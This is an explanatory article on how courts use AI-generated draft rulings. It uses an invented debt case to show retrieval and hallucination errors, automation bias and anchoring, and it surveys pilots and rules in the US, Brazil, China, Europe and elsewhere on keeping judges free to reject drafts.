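# AI-generated draft court decisions and the judge's freedom to reject them

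## What is an AI draft decision, and what does "non-binding" mean?

An AI draft decision, or AI draft, is a proposed ruling, or the reasons for one, that software generates for a judge to adopt, change or reject. Most current tools use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible new text in response to an instruction. Law clerks and research attorneys have long written memoranda and proposed rulings for judges, who review them before signing a decision. An AI draft replaces all or part of such a text. The draft is non-binding if it has no legal force until a judge adopts it and the judge can reject it without permission or a special reason.

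### A contested debt claim

In an invented case, a lender sues a former customer for €6,000: €5,100 in unpaid loan and a €900 default fee. The loan fell due in May 2021, and the lender sued in January 2025. The borrower replies that he transferred €1,200 in early 2021, which the lender never credited, and that the lender sued too late because local law gives creditors three years. According to the lender, the borrower acknowledged the debt in a letter in June 2022, and a written acknowledgement restarts the three years. If he loses, the borrower wants time to pay. All the evidence is on paper. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), list roughly this kind of dispute for pilot projects: claims for fixed sums, small claims and payment orders in which the evidence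 is purely documentary.

The judge or a member of her staff begins by uploading the case file. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in a hypothetical age discrimination case he would upload everything and then ask for statements that appear discriminatory. Some tools need less prompting. According to a column in the Daily Journal, judges in Los Angeles are testing a product from the American company Learned Hand, which advertises a program that maps the issues, structures the arguments and picks out the disputed facts before it produces a "first draft". In the debt claim, the software lists two issues, the missing payment and the time limit.

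The next step is retrieval. A language model does not contain this particular file and cannot reliably reproduce the exact wording of a statute, so the software splits the documents and legal sources into passages, selects those closest in meaning to the question, and passes them to the model with the instruction. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026), a technical paper on drafting judgments by machine, attributes both missed material and irrelevant results to this kind of matching, which does not break complicated facts down into precise legal queries. In the debt claim, a search for "acknowledgement of debt" finds the letter of June 2022, since the letter is about the loan. It misses the annex to the contract that sets the default fee, because neither party argued about the fee and nothing in the query resembles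 it.

The model generates the draft from the selected passages. The draft contains findings that the borrower paid the €1,200 and that his letter acknowledged the debt, and an order that he pay the remaining €4,800 in twelve monthly instalments of €400. Software can reach the result before it writes the reasons. *JUSTICE* (2026) describes a research system that retrieves the relevant law and a precedent, forms a preliminary conclusion, and then writes the judgment around it. No court is reported to use this system.

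The borrower's letter did not acknowledge the debt. In it he said that he had received the lender's demand, did not accept that he owed anything, and wanted to see a statement of account. The draft therefore contradicts its own source. CEPEJ treats this as one of two kinds of "hallucination"; in the other, the model adds something false, such as a statute that does not exist. On a correct reading of the letter, the three years ran out in May 2024 and the lender gets nothing.

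The judge then reads the draft, edits it and signs. The Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles tool links its output to the source material in the case file, so a tool of that kind would let the judge open the letter directly from the draft. Court officials there require judges to review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). In the debt claim, the figure of €4,800 is only text until the judge's signature makes it a judgment that the lender can enforce. D Y Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, has proposed as a first test for AI in courts that "a human being decides and signs", as Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* records. A judge who is given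 a finished draft can sign it while deciding very little.

### The parts of a judgment

Formats vary by country, but a judgment usually identifies the parties and then gives findings of fact, reasons and an operative order. The findings establish what happened, for example that the borrower transferred €1,200 and wrote a letter with a certain content. The reasons apply the law to those facts and explain why the claim is or is not out of time. Only the operative order changes anyone's legal position, by dismissing the claim or setting what the borrower must pay and when. *JUSTICE* uses much the same division for Chinese judgments.

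An AI draft may cover all of this or a single part. A court might use software only to summarise the evidence, only to write up reasons for a result the judge has supplied, or to produce a complete ruling, including the order. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the parts depend on one another. Suppose the court in the debt claim had asked only for a neutral summary of the facts, and the summary had included the line "in June 2022 the defendant acknowledged the debt". A judge who accepted that line would have little left to decide about the time limit. The judges who spoke to Minnesota Lawyer said that they do not rely on AI to decide how they will rule. Even so, if a judge relies on an AI summary without reading the letter, the summary may settle part of the case.

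### Discretion, formal freedom and effective freedom

"Non-binding" describes the legal status of the draft. People often confuse it with judicial discretion, which is a judge's freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. If the law leaves the terms of repayment in the debt claim to the judge, she may allow twelve months or thirty, or refuse instalments altogether, without making a legal mistake. She has no discretion over whether the letter acknowledged the debt, because that question has only one correct answer, and a court of appeal can find that she got it wrong.

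A judge's power to reject the draft is wider than her discretion, since it extends to every sentence, including those on which the law allows only one answer. Here, "formal freedom" means this legal power to reject a draft. Where the draft is wrong in law or in fact, the judge's duty to decide correctly also obliges her to use this power. The distinction between formal freedom and discretion matters in practice. If software drafts only findings of fact, a court could truthfully announce that it plays no part in the judges' discretion, even though those findings might determine who wins nearly every case.

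CEPEJ gives a fairly complete description of formal freedom. It says that AI outputs shall never bind a judge and that no rule may make their use mandatory. It also says that a judge does not have to give specific reasons for departing from a proposal, and that she should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions at all. If the judge in the debt claim could sign the draft without comment but had to file a memorandum whenever she changed it, the draft would still be non-binding in the narrow sense that she could refuse it, but refusing would take more work than agreeing.

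Effective freedom is the ability to notice that a draft should be rejected and to reject it without an unmanageable amount of extra work. Both abilities can fail in the debt claim. To notice the error, the judge has to open the letter, but she has no particular reason to when the paragraph is fluent, the date is correct and the link works. If she does open it and rejects the finding on the letter, she also has to discard the order and the reasons that depend on that finding, then write a dismissal to replace a text that was ready for signature. That work is tolerable on a quiet afternoon but may not be when forty files are due by Friday, even though her legal powers are the same on both days.

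A judge either has formal freedom or lacks it, and the rules usually make clear which. Effective freedom varies by degree with workload, the tool's layout, the judge's experience and her court's attitude. CEPEJ evidently does not consider formal freedom sufficient. It counts direct or indirect pressure to follow AI recommendations as a threat to judicial independence, and it advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible.

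### Draft-first and decision-first workflows

It matters when the draft reaches the judge. In a draft-first workflow, she sees a proposed outcome before she has formed a view of the case. She opens the debt claim, finds the order for €4,800 in twelve instalments with reasons attached, and then reads the documents with that result in mind. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* quotes an anonymous Los Angeles judge who feared that, if such drafts were used for petitions alleging racial bias, courts would treat the draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis".

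In a decision-first workflow, the judge decides the outcome and the software then writes it up. Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, describes a detailed version in *AI in Chambers* (2025). He excludes generative AI from the initial review, in which the judge reads the briefs and the record and settles the direction of the analysis. The software then prepares a memorandum that summarises the facts and arguments without any conclusion, and the judge tests it with questions, for instance by asking for the strongest argument on each side. She requests a draft only "once a position is set", and her instruction states both the result and the reasons. A person then checks every factual assertion against the record. In the debt claim, the judge would read the letter herself, conclude that the lender sued too late, and tell the software to draft a dismissal on that ground.

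The order of steps protects the outcome from the software's suggestion, though not completely. Schlegel's memorandum arrives before the judge has fixed her position, so a misdescription of the letter could still influence her. His safeguard is that she has already read the original. The order also has a weakness. If the judge skimmed the letter and mistook it for an acknowledgement, the software would supply polished reasons for her mistake, whereas writing them herself might have sent her back to the text. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen whose judges decide first, have a model generate the reasoning and then revise it. They argue that this arrangement may amplify errors by reinforcing what judges already believe, although their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence.

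A judge may also work decision-first on one issue and draft-first on another. For example, she may decide for herself that a claim was filed in time and let the software propose the terms of payment.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when checking the evidence oneself would have shown it to be wrong. Psychologists described it in aviation and other technical settings well before today's language models. The European Union's AI Act now mentions it by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output. They see particular potential for influence where the law assumes that a human makes the decision but a machine in fact steers it.

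In *Automation*, a research report for NASA, Skitka divides the errors this bias produces into errors of commission and errors of omission. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The judge makes this error if, with the letter in the file in front of her, she adopts the finding that the borrower acknowledged his debt.

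An error of omission happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Suppose instead that the letter did acknowledge the debt, and that the law lets a court strike out an excessive default fee even if the debtor never complains. The draft has no paragraph on the fee because retrieval missed the annex. The judge carefully checks each paragraph, finds them all accurate, and orders the borrower to pay a €900 fee that the judge would have struck out had she read the contract. This error is harder to catch by reviewing the draft, however carefully, because nothing in it is false.

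Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on a later judgment, even when it deserves no weight. *AI-Assisted Judging* (Sivri, 2025), a master's thesis, applies the idea to judges who rely too heavily on the first information they see, such as a sentencing recommendation. In the debt claim, a judge working alone might have given the borrower thirty months to pay. The draft proposes twelve, which nothing in the file supports. She thinks that is harsh and settles on eighteen. A figure in the lender's pleadings could have had the same effect.

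The example also complicates the override rate, a statistic that courts and researchers might want to use, which is the share of machine recommendations or drafts that the human reviewer changes or rejects. The order for eighteen months would count as an override. The judge used her formal freedom to depart from the proposal, but it still moved her most of the way from thirty months to twelve.

### Two questions

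*AI-Judicial Simulation*, by Akdemir, Lim, Paterson and Webb, uses the term "simulated judgments" for an emerging practice in which language models contribute to judicial opinions while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control and responsibility" for the decision. A judge who signs a decision is responsible for it, but she may not have controlled what the court took to be true. That control depends on what she read and when, and on whether she was realistically able to disagree.

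The first question is therefore one of principle. If judges noticed every bad draft and rejected it without difficulty, would their formal freedom be enough to make each ruling the judge's own decision and preserve its democratic legitimacy? Democratic legitimacy here means that the public can trace the power behind a ruling to the people, through law and lawful appointment, and that someone answers for how that power is used. The second question is whether judges keep effective freedom in practice when drafts are fluent and usually right, and other cases are waiting.

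## How do courts use AI drafts today?

Courts in Brazil and China have introduced software that drafts rulings, while Los Angeles is running a pilot and Taiwan has postponed its planned test. Individual judges also experiment with commercial tools and do not always disclose it.

### How common AI drafting is

The best figures come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges, carried out for a project led from Northwestern University. The researchers divided 1,738 active judges into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, drew 502 names at random in proportion to the size of each group, and received 112 replies (22.3%). More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work. Only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never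 used any.

Far fewer judges used AI for drafting than used it at all. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about particular tasks, two (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three said they used it to edit such documents. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Two judges ticked "make decisions", which the questionnaire did not define.

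The drafting figure is probably too low for judges' chambers as a whole. Even if the judges who replied were typical, two out of 110 is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. Judges also reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and several did not know about their staff's use. Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools but later said that they did not use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues warn that judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to answer, and they treat the six replies from appeals judges as anecdotal. About a third of the judges permit or encourage AI use in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, and roughly a quarter have no official policy.

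*Judicial use of generative AI*, a project of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and a partner, draws on interviews in October and November 2025 with thirteen early adopters, state and federal judges in ten states. The main benefit they named was saving time, and all thirteen said that judges must remain "the deciders". That statement of principle is presumably sincere, but a draft may influence a judge without the judge knowing it, so interviews are a poor way to find out how often that happens.

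### The Los Angeles pilot

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of AI software from the company Learned Hand. The court provides the software to six civil judges and their research attorneys under a contract worth roughly $314,000, LAist reported. The software combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

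The AI software in the Los Angeles County courts' pilot can produce a tentative ruling, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that lawyers know which way the court is leaning and can argue against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the software condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts using samples of the judge's own writing. The pilot mainly covers civil motions, including requests for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and for approval of class-action settlements. Court officials require judges to review and edit the drafts, and promised an independent review of AI-assisted orders before publication.

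Klapper also told the Los Angeles Times that a process called "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a generated order against the facts and the cited cases. This check could catch the misread letter in the debt claim, but it would be less useful for the missing paragraph on the default fee, since there is no sentence to check. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May 2026 it had not published any results.

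People inside the court have given different accounts of how judges use the tool. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters, in a report carried by LAist, that the judges and their attorneys mainly use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings. In the same report, a court spokesperson said that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided and remains "several months, if not years" from implementing this type of tool. The contract does allow tests on live cases. Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, replied in April to a critical column by an appellate judge. His reply, *No 'Horror' here* (2026), describes a tool that "might, someday" help with first drafts. In June he went further, saying it is "not true" that judges are using generative AI to draft orders, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior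 Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026).

Most of this fits together if the six judges have the software write rulings in closed cases and then compare the results with what the court decided. The account of Samantha Jessner, a judge in the pilot, fits less well. She told Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that she uses Learned Hand for research and that AI helps her draft rulings once she has decided. Litigants can't settle the matter, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written a document entirely, and officials refused to tell CalMatters whether the parties know that the court is testing the tool on their cases.

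The contract also permits use of the tool in criminal cases, for motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction, though the court has not extended it to them. At a lunch in March, the two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the software could one day generate tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Slayton and Klapper denied any plan to do this. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would allow it.

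This would be a much riskier use than a draft on a routine civil motion. Prisoners file these petitions directly, and the court appoints a lawyer only if a petition appears to have merit. If the judge received an AI draft at that first stage, the prisoner might have no lawyer to point out what it missed.

### Michigan, Riverside and Florida

The Michigan Supreme Court has used the same product for a different task since the summer of 2025, reviewing applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases, a court spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. Learned Hand (2025), the vendor, says in its press release that the contract followed a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. The release gives no results from that comparison, and a vendor's announcement is weak evidence of quality.

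The Michigan contract gives the court's staff access to the software, which the company calls a "law clerk for law clerks". The staff therefore stand between the software and the justices who decide. A staff member may check the output and discard a poor analysis. But if the staff member accepts it and uses it to write a memorandum, the justices may have no way to tell which parts came from the software. Neither the company nor the court has said whether the software recommends granting or refusing an application.

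Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, has a $10,000 agreement with the company. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases may use the tool, mostly for research memoranda, and the court's chief executive told CalMatters that they do not use it for tentative rulings. In emails that CalMatters obtained, the court and the company discussed further uses. Klapper asked for the tasks "that generate the most pain". A court executive listed disputes over evidence-gathering and lawyers' fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested tasks with the largest paper records, including death penalty habeas petitions, in which a condemned prisoner challenges the conviction or sentence. Choosing tasks by the amount of paper is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't take into account whether a court can tolerate mistakes in them.

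In Florida, the 14th Circuit Court is testing AI tools on both old and active cases. Its chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that preliminary results were "very positive". He said that once the judge has decided, a draft is a starting point to which the judge adds facts, case law and findings.

### Frankfurt, Taiwan and the Estonian story

Frankfurt's local court receives thousands of similar compensation claims from passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled. Hesse's state justice ministry and IBM developed a prototype for these cases called Frauke (*Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator Elektronisch*, or electronic judgment configurator). The software extracts recurring details from the file, such as the flight number and the length of the delay. The judge decides the claim, and Frauke then proposes passages from the court's earlier judgments that fit the decision. The judge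 assembles the final text from these passages and edits it.

Frauke is an older kind of tool than the language models in Los Angeles. It takes its passages from existing judgments, so it is less likely to invent a legal rule. It can still extract a wrong date or offer a passage that does not suit the case. It is unclear whether the court has moved from testing the prototype to using it routinely.

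In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced a more ambitious plan for a generative AI system that would write complete draft rulings in two kinds of criminal case, drink-driving and assisting fraud, for instance by lending a bank account to a swindler. Courts receive many similar cases of both kinds. The Judicial Yuan said judges would remain responsible for checking the drafts. It postponed a planned test of the system after criticism, and it is unclear whether judges have since used it in real cases.

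Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that it had no project to build a "robot judge" for small claims. A 2019 magazine article had spread the story that Estonia built one, and lists of courts using AI often repeat it.

### Brazil's court-built tools

Brazilian courts have built several drafting tools of their own, and *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes four. The Rio de Janeiro state court developed ASSIS, which works inside the court's case management system and generates drafts or summaries at a judge's request, using the case file and existing case law. The labour courts have ChatJT, which is trained on decisions from every level of the labour judiciary and meant to bring rulings into line with precedent. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional questions, uses Logos to help prepare draft rulings and assessments of cases. The Supreme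 Court uses MARIA more narrowly, to generate summaries and headnotes for opinions, which the justices then edit and approve.

Before any of these tools existed, individual judges were using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often through personal subscriptions, and they have continued to do so. The National Council of Justice, which administers most of the judiciary, responded in March 2025 with binding rules whose requirements include human review of generated text. Ferrari is a federal judge who helped draft those rules, so *JudgeGPT* is well informed about Brazil but written by an insider. It contains no figures on how often judges change the output of ASSIS or Logos.

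Brazil's caseload explains much of the interest in AI drafts. In 2023 the country had about 83.8 million active proceedings, and parties settled only around 12% of cases. The average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, which Ferrari and colleagues put at about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day without hearings, interim orders or breaks, that leaves 56 minutes for each ruling, including the reading. Judges can hardly be expected to write every ruling from scratch, and before AI they presumably relied heavily on standard texts and assistants' drafts.

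The same figures show why judges there could easily lose their effective freedom to reject a draft. If a draft saves half an hour and the court uses that time to clear another case, the judge has no more time to check the draft than she had before.

### China's similar-case systems and alerts

China's national Same Type Case Reference system finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments, according to Ferrari and colleagues. It relies on a very large supply of past decisions, which the Supreme People's Court ordered courts to publish from 2014. Local systems include Shanghai's "System 206" and Hangzhou's Xiao Zhi 3.0. The caseload argument also applies in China, where the number of cases has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1978 and the number of judges threefold.

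A list of similar cases can influence a judge even without a draft decision. If nine of ten comparable defendants received sentences of eight to ten months, the judge has that range as an anchor. It may be a good anchor, since similar cases should usually have similar outcomes. But the software selects which cases count as similar, and it may not account for the fact that makes the judge's case different.

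Some Chinese courts have reportedly added software that compares a judge's proposed outcome with the results of similar cases and warns if the outcome falls far outside the usual range. Jiangsu province ran an early version. It is hard to establish from outside China how many courts use such alerts today or what a judge must do after receiving one.

A judge can discard a draft without anyone noticing, whereas an alert marks her disagreement with past practice and may leave a record of it. If court managers can see that record, departing from the usual outcome could count against her even when she is right. Ferrari and colleagues observe that automated systems make it easier to monitor Chinese judges and standardise their work. Their account of China relies on public documents and secondary literature, while their account of Brazil draws on first-hand knowledge. An alert could also protect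 the parties by catching a typing error or an outcome that the judge cannot justify. Its effect depends on who receives it and whether the judge has to explain herself.

In the Shenzhen court that Liu and Li studied, by contrast, the judge decides first and the model then writes the reasons.

### The courts' case for drafts

American courts defend drafting tools mainly by pointing to their workload. Riff cites "vast increases in civil filings" in Los Angeles over the past few years, and the court's presiding judge points out that a single case may come with thousands of pages. Klapper expects the workload to grow because people without lawyers can now use chatbots to write their own court papers. He told the Los Angeles Times that when he was a clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he could not find five spare hours to read the motions. The workload argument deserves to be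 taken seriously, because a late decision can harm a litigant as badly as a careless one. Supporters also say that the tools would help most in courts where judges have no team of clerks.

The time savings are most credible for work that comes before the decision. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge and co-author of the Northwestern survey, told Wu that his clerks used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on a chronology that AI now produces instantly. The evidence is weaker for complete rulings. Ferrari and colleagues mention systems that can cut processing time by more than half, but the figure comes from IBM, which sells such systems. A fair measure would also include the time a judge spends checking the draft against the file and, if the draft is bad, replacing it.

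Routine motions are the most promising place to start. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles District Attorney and a critic of the pilot, accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive tasks such as assessing summary judgment motions, which often cite the same cases and paragraphs. But a motion that is routine in form can still contain an unusual fact, as the invented debt claim did.

The other argument is consistency, which is an aim of both ChatJT and Logos. Klapper has said that people should get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. John Kralik, who retired after sixteen years as a judge in Los Angeles, disagrees with that remark in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026). Trial judges often face questions that no court has settled, and Kralik argues that appeal courts make better law when they can draw on several different answers. He also fears that one error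 in a program could spread through an entire trial court. Klapper's example is also odd, because Virginia and California have different laws, so the same facts should sometimes lead to different results.

Consistency is a stronger argument for AI drafts where the law is settled and judges differ only because some are tired, hurried or careless. Two passengers on the same delayed flight should not receive different compensation because their claims reached different judges. Drafts could help in such cases if the shared text is correct.

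### The District Attorney's objection

Hochman calls the use of AI to generate rulings "problematic", mainly because of its influence on judges rather than the risk of invented citations. He told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling "greatly influences what the judge's position should be" if it arrives before the judge has taken a position. A Los Angeles judge who is not in the pilot also told the paper that even a judge who does not adopt the AI's proposal may reason from it.

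Hochman made the point about drafts from human clerks and assistants, and then extended it to software. That complicates the court's defence, because its chief spokesman, Rob Oftring, says research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with research, analysis and drafting without supplanting the judge's independent role. If Hochman is right, drafts written by staff already had the same problem. One could answer that courts have used such drafts for decades and that nobody considers their rulings illegitimate.

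But the comparison with clerks has limits. Kralik recalls throwing away the work of some research attorneys and learning to trust others. His last one knew his views and followed his approach. A judge can ask a clerk how carefully she read a document, and can have her reassigned if her work is poor. Software can imitate a judge's prose style from samples, but that is different from learning when the judge wants to hear about a doubt. One product may also draft for many judges at once, so its tendencies would affect far more cases than any single clerk's.

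Hochman's objection is a prediction about how judges behave, and no one has published evidence from the pilot that tests it. The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft could meet all these standards and still sway a judge who would otherwise have reached a different lawful result.

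### Draft-first or decision-first

Hochman's concern applies fully only if the judge sees the draft before she decides. The table sorts the systems on that basis.

| System | Order of steps | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (Learned Hand) | Draft-first possible; one participating judge says she decides first | Pilot, contract into early 2027; use in live cases disputed |
| Michigan Supreme Court (Learned Hand) | Unclear; staff use it before the justices decide | Contracted in August 2025 |
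| Frankfurt (Frauke) | Decision-first | Prototype; routine use unclear |
| Taiwan (Judicial Yuan) | Draft-first as planned | Postponed; no confirmed use |
| Brazil (ASSIS, Logos) | Depends on what the judge requests | Launched |
| China (Same Type Case Reference) | Comparable outcomes can arrive first | In use |
| Shenzhen | Decision-first | In use when Liu and Li studied it |

Several of these entries are uncertain because whether a judge decides before seeing a draft often depends on the judge, not the software. Jessner, Patterson and Rodriguez say they decide before they ask for a draft. Another judge using the same product could upload the file, request a tentative ruling and read that first, and her finished ruling would look the same. Frauke makes this harder because it selects passages to match an outcome the judge has already supplied.

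## What does the law require of the judge?

The choice of software rarely determines whether a judge decides before or after she reads a draft, so any firm answer must come from the rules that bind or guide her. Rule-makers have taken three approaches. The Council of Europe, China and Brazil permit AI drafts but deny them binding force. The European Union regulates the quality of human review. Quebec's courts tell judges not to let a machine formulate their reasons. A ruling on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice complicates these approaches, because under it a recommendation can legally count as a decision even when someone else had the power to reject it.

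### Drafts without binding force

CEPEJ adopted its guidelines in December 2025. They are advice to judges and to the authorities that run the courts, so litigants cannot enforce them. CEPEJ states firmly that outputs "shall never be binding on judges", but uses weaker wording for how judges handle drafts. Judges "should" understand the limits of the tool and "should thoroughly review" everything it generates before using it in a decision.

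The guidelines also reserve decision-making, legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence for the judge, and allow generative AI to do only auxiliary or preparatory work. A strict reading would exclude the draft in the debt claim, which assessed a letter, applied the time limit and ordered payment. Yet CEPEJ also foresees software that proposes drafts in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. A court should use such software only in the last phase of a gradual introduction, after good results in the earlier phases, a specific approval and a plan for going back. The two passages are compatible only if a judge can receive proposed reasoning without delegating her own, which depends on how she reviews the draft.

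CEPEJ's recommendations on who switches the tool on are also in some tension. It wants judges to be able to opt out, but it also recommends that they should not have to activate the system themselves and that procedural law should fix its use in advance. If a draft appears in every file by default, a judge who prefers to read the evidence first has to take an extra step.

CEPEJ is stricter about cases that affect fundamental rights, involve minors, or could deprive someone of their liberty, where it would confine generative AI to technical support. Taiwan's plan for drink-driving rulings would probably exceed that limit, as would draft rulings on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, though neither place belongs to the Council of Europe. CEPEJ also gives the parties a right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce, while Los Angeles requires disclosure only when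 AI has written the entire document.

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its December 2022 opinions on judicial AI. Under the opinions, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. Its results may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. Judges may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The opinions are a policy document from the highest court to the courts below it, not a statute. They protect a judge's formal freedom quite well, but this protection does not by itself remove the pressure that alerts about unusual outcomes can create.

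Brazil has gone further, because its rules bind judges. The National Council of Justice issued Resolution 615/2025 on 11 March 2025, and it replaced a 2020 resolution after a 120-day transition. According to Ferrari and colleagues, a human must review AI-generated text before it enters a decision or a draft opinion, and no ruling may rest on AI output alone. Judges may not use generative AI to determine the outcome or ask it what to decide. The reasoning and judgment must remain "both formally and substantively human".

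That last requirement is more demanding than a ban on binding outputs. A judge who signs a draft without reading it has made a formally human decision, but it is hard to see what is substantively human about it. The ban on asking what to decide also affects the order of work. Suppose a judge asks ASSIS, the Rio de Janeiro court's tool, for a draft ruling in the debt claim without saying who should win. The software has to pick a winner, so she has in effect asked it what to decide. If she first tells it to dismiss the claim because the lender sued too late, she has made that decision herself. Read literally, the resolution comes close to requiring a decision-first workflow, even though Brazilian courts run tools that can also work draft-first.

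The resolution classifies AI tools as low, medium or high risk and requires regular review of high-risk systems. Courts must register every tool on a national platform and train their judges, particularly on algorithmic bias and the ethical limits of automation. AI outputs must be open to explanation, verification and challenge. These duties make it easier to find out which tools a court uses, but they do not specify how much of the file a judge with less than an hour for each ruling must read before she has "reviewed" a draft.

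### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is a product safety law. It classifies systems by risk and puts most duties on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, and some on the deployer, which here would be the court. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies judicial tools as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool that drafts whole rulings easily fits that description.

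High-risk systems are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. Recital 61, which explains the rule but is not binding, says AI may support a judge's decision-making but not replace it, and treats the final decision as a human activity. It excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments before publication, from the high-risk category.

The high-risk duties for court tools do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A European court that introduces a drafting tool before then will have to rely on data protection law, national law and advice such as CEPEJ's.

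Even after that date, some tools will escape. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and this includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is open to systems that meet at least one of four conditions:

- they perform a narrow procedural task;
- they improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
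- they detect departures from earlier decision patterns and are not meant to replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review;
- they carry out a task that only prepares an assessment.

A tool that proposes the order in the debt claim should not qualify, since its purpose is to influence the outcome. A tool that only summarises files is a closer case. Its provider could argue that a summary only prepares the judge's assessment, but one wrong line about the letter of June 2022 could settle the dispute over the time limit. If a tool writes up a result the judge has already reached, its provider could make a stronger argument based on the condition about completed human work, as long as the tool adds no findings of its own.

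Laux and Ruschemeier regard the exemption as a gap in protection. Providers decide for themselves whether it applies, and no authority checks their decision before the system launches. The conditions for the exemption also take no account of automation bias, although people can rely too much on a system even when its provider built it only to support a decision. None of the Act's rules on human oversight cover an exempt system, so a wrong classification removes the safeguard that might have limited the damage.

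Article 14 requires providers to design systems that remain high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

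The power to disregard the output gives the overseer formal freedom, and the clauses on awareness, competence and support are meant to secure some effective freedom as well.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt it, partly because Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions but not the other causes of automation bias. Psychologists also link the bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which depend on the person and the court. Article 26(2) covers the court but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a duty to notify. In the debt claim, a vendor could add a sentence above each draft to warn that people over-rely on AI. The judge would then be aware of the problem, but the warning would not reduce a workload of forty files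 due by Friday.

They also point out that being aware of bias and reducing it are different aims. A lighter caseload might make a judge less likely to sign a bad draft without making her more conscious of her own tendencies. A duty that covers only awareness therefore leaves out some of the measures most likely to help.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves that automation bias occurred. Researchers normally establish a bias through experiments or by studying a series of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence, for instance from someone who examines the records and time stamps of a court's decisions for signs of inattention. They add that one can call a result biased only if one knows the unbiased result, and that legal proceedings offer no outside standard of correctness,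 since the only check on one legal procedure is another.

The Act's text can answer some of this criticism. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who never checks whether its warnings work has not met that standard. They also consider it plausible that Article 26(2) obliges courts to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as courts control its causes. On that reading, the wording is poor but workable. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

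There is also a reasonable case for weak wording. Researchers do not yet know which remedies work best in which settings, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. A statute that prescribed one remedy could keep a bad one in force for years. It could also make reviewers too skeptical, so that they reject correct drafts and harm the people whose cases they decide. Product safety law is also poorly suited to setting a judge's caseload. If the EU told national courts how many files a judge may handle in a week, it would raise a different objection about judicial independence. National governments and court administrations are better placed to set caseloads, though many have had that power for decades and still leave their judges with too many cases.

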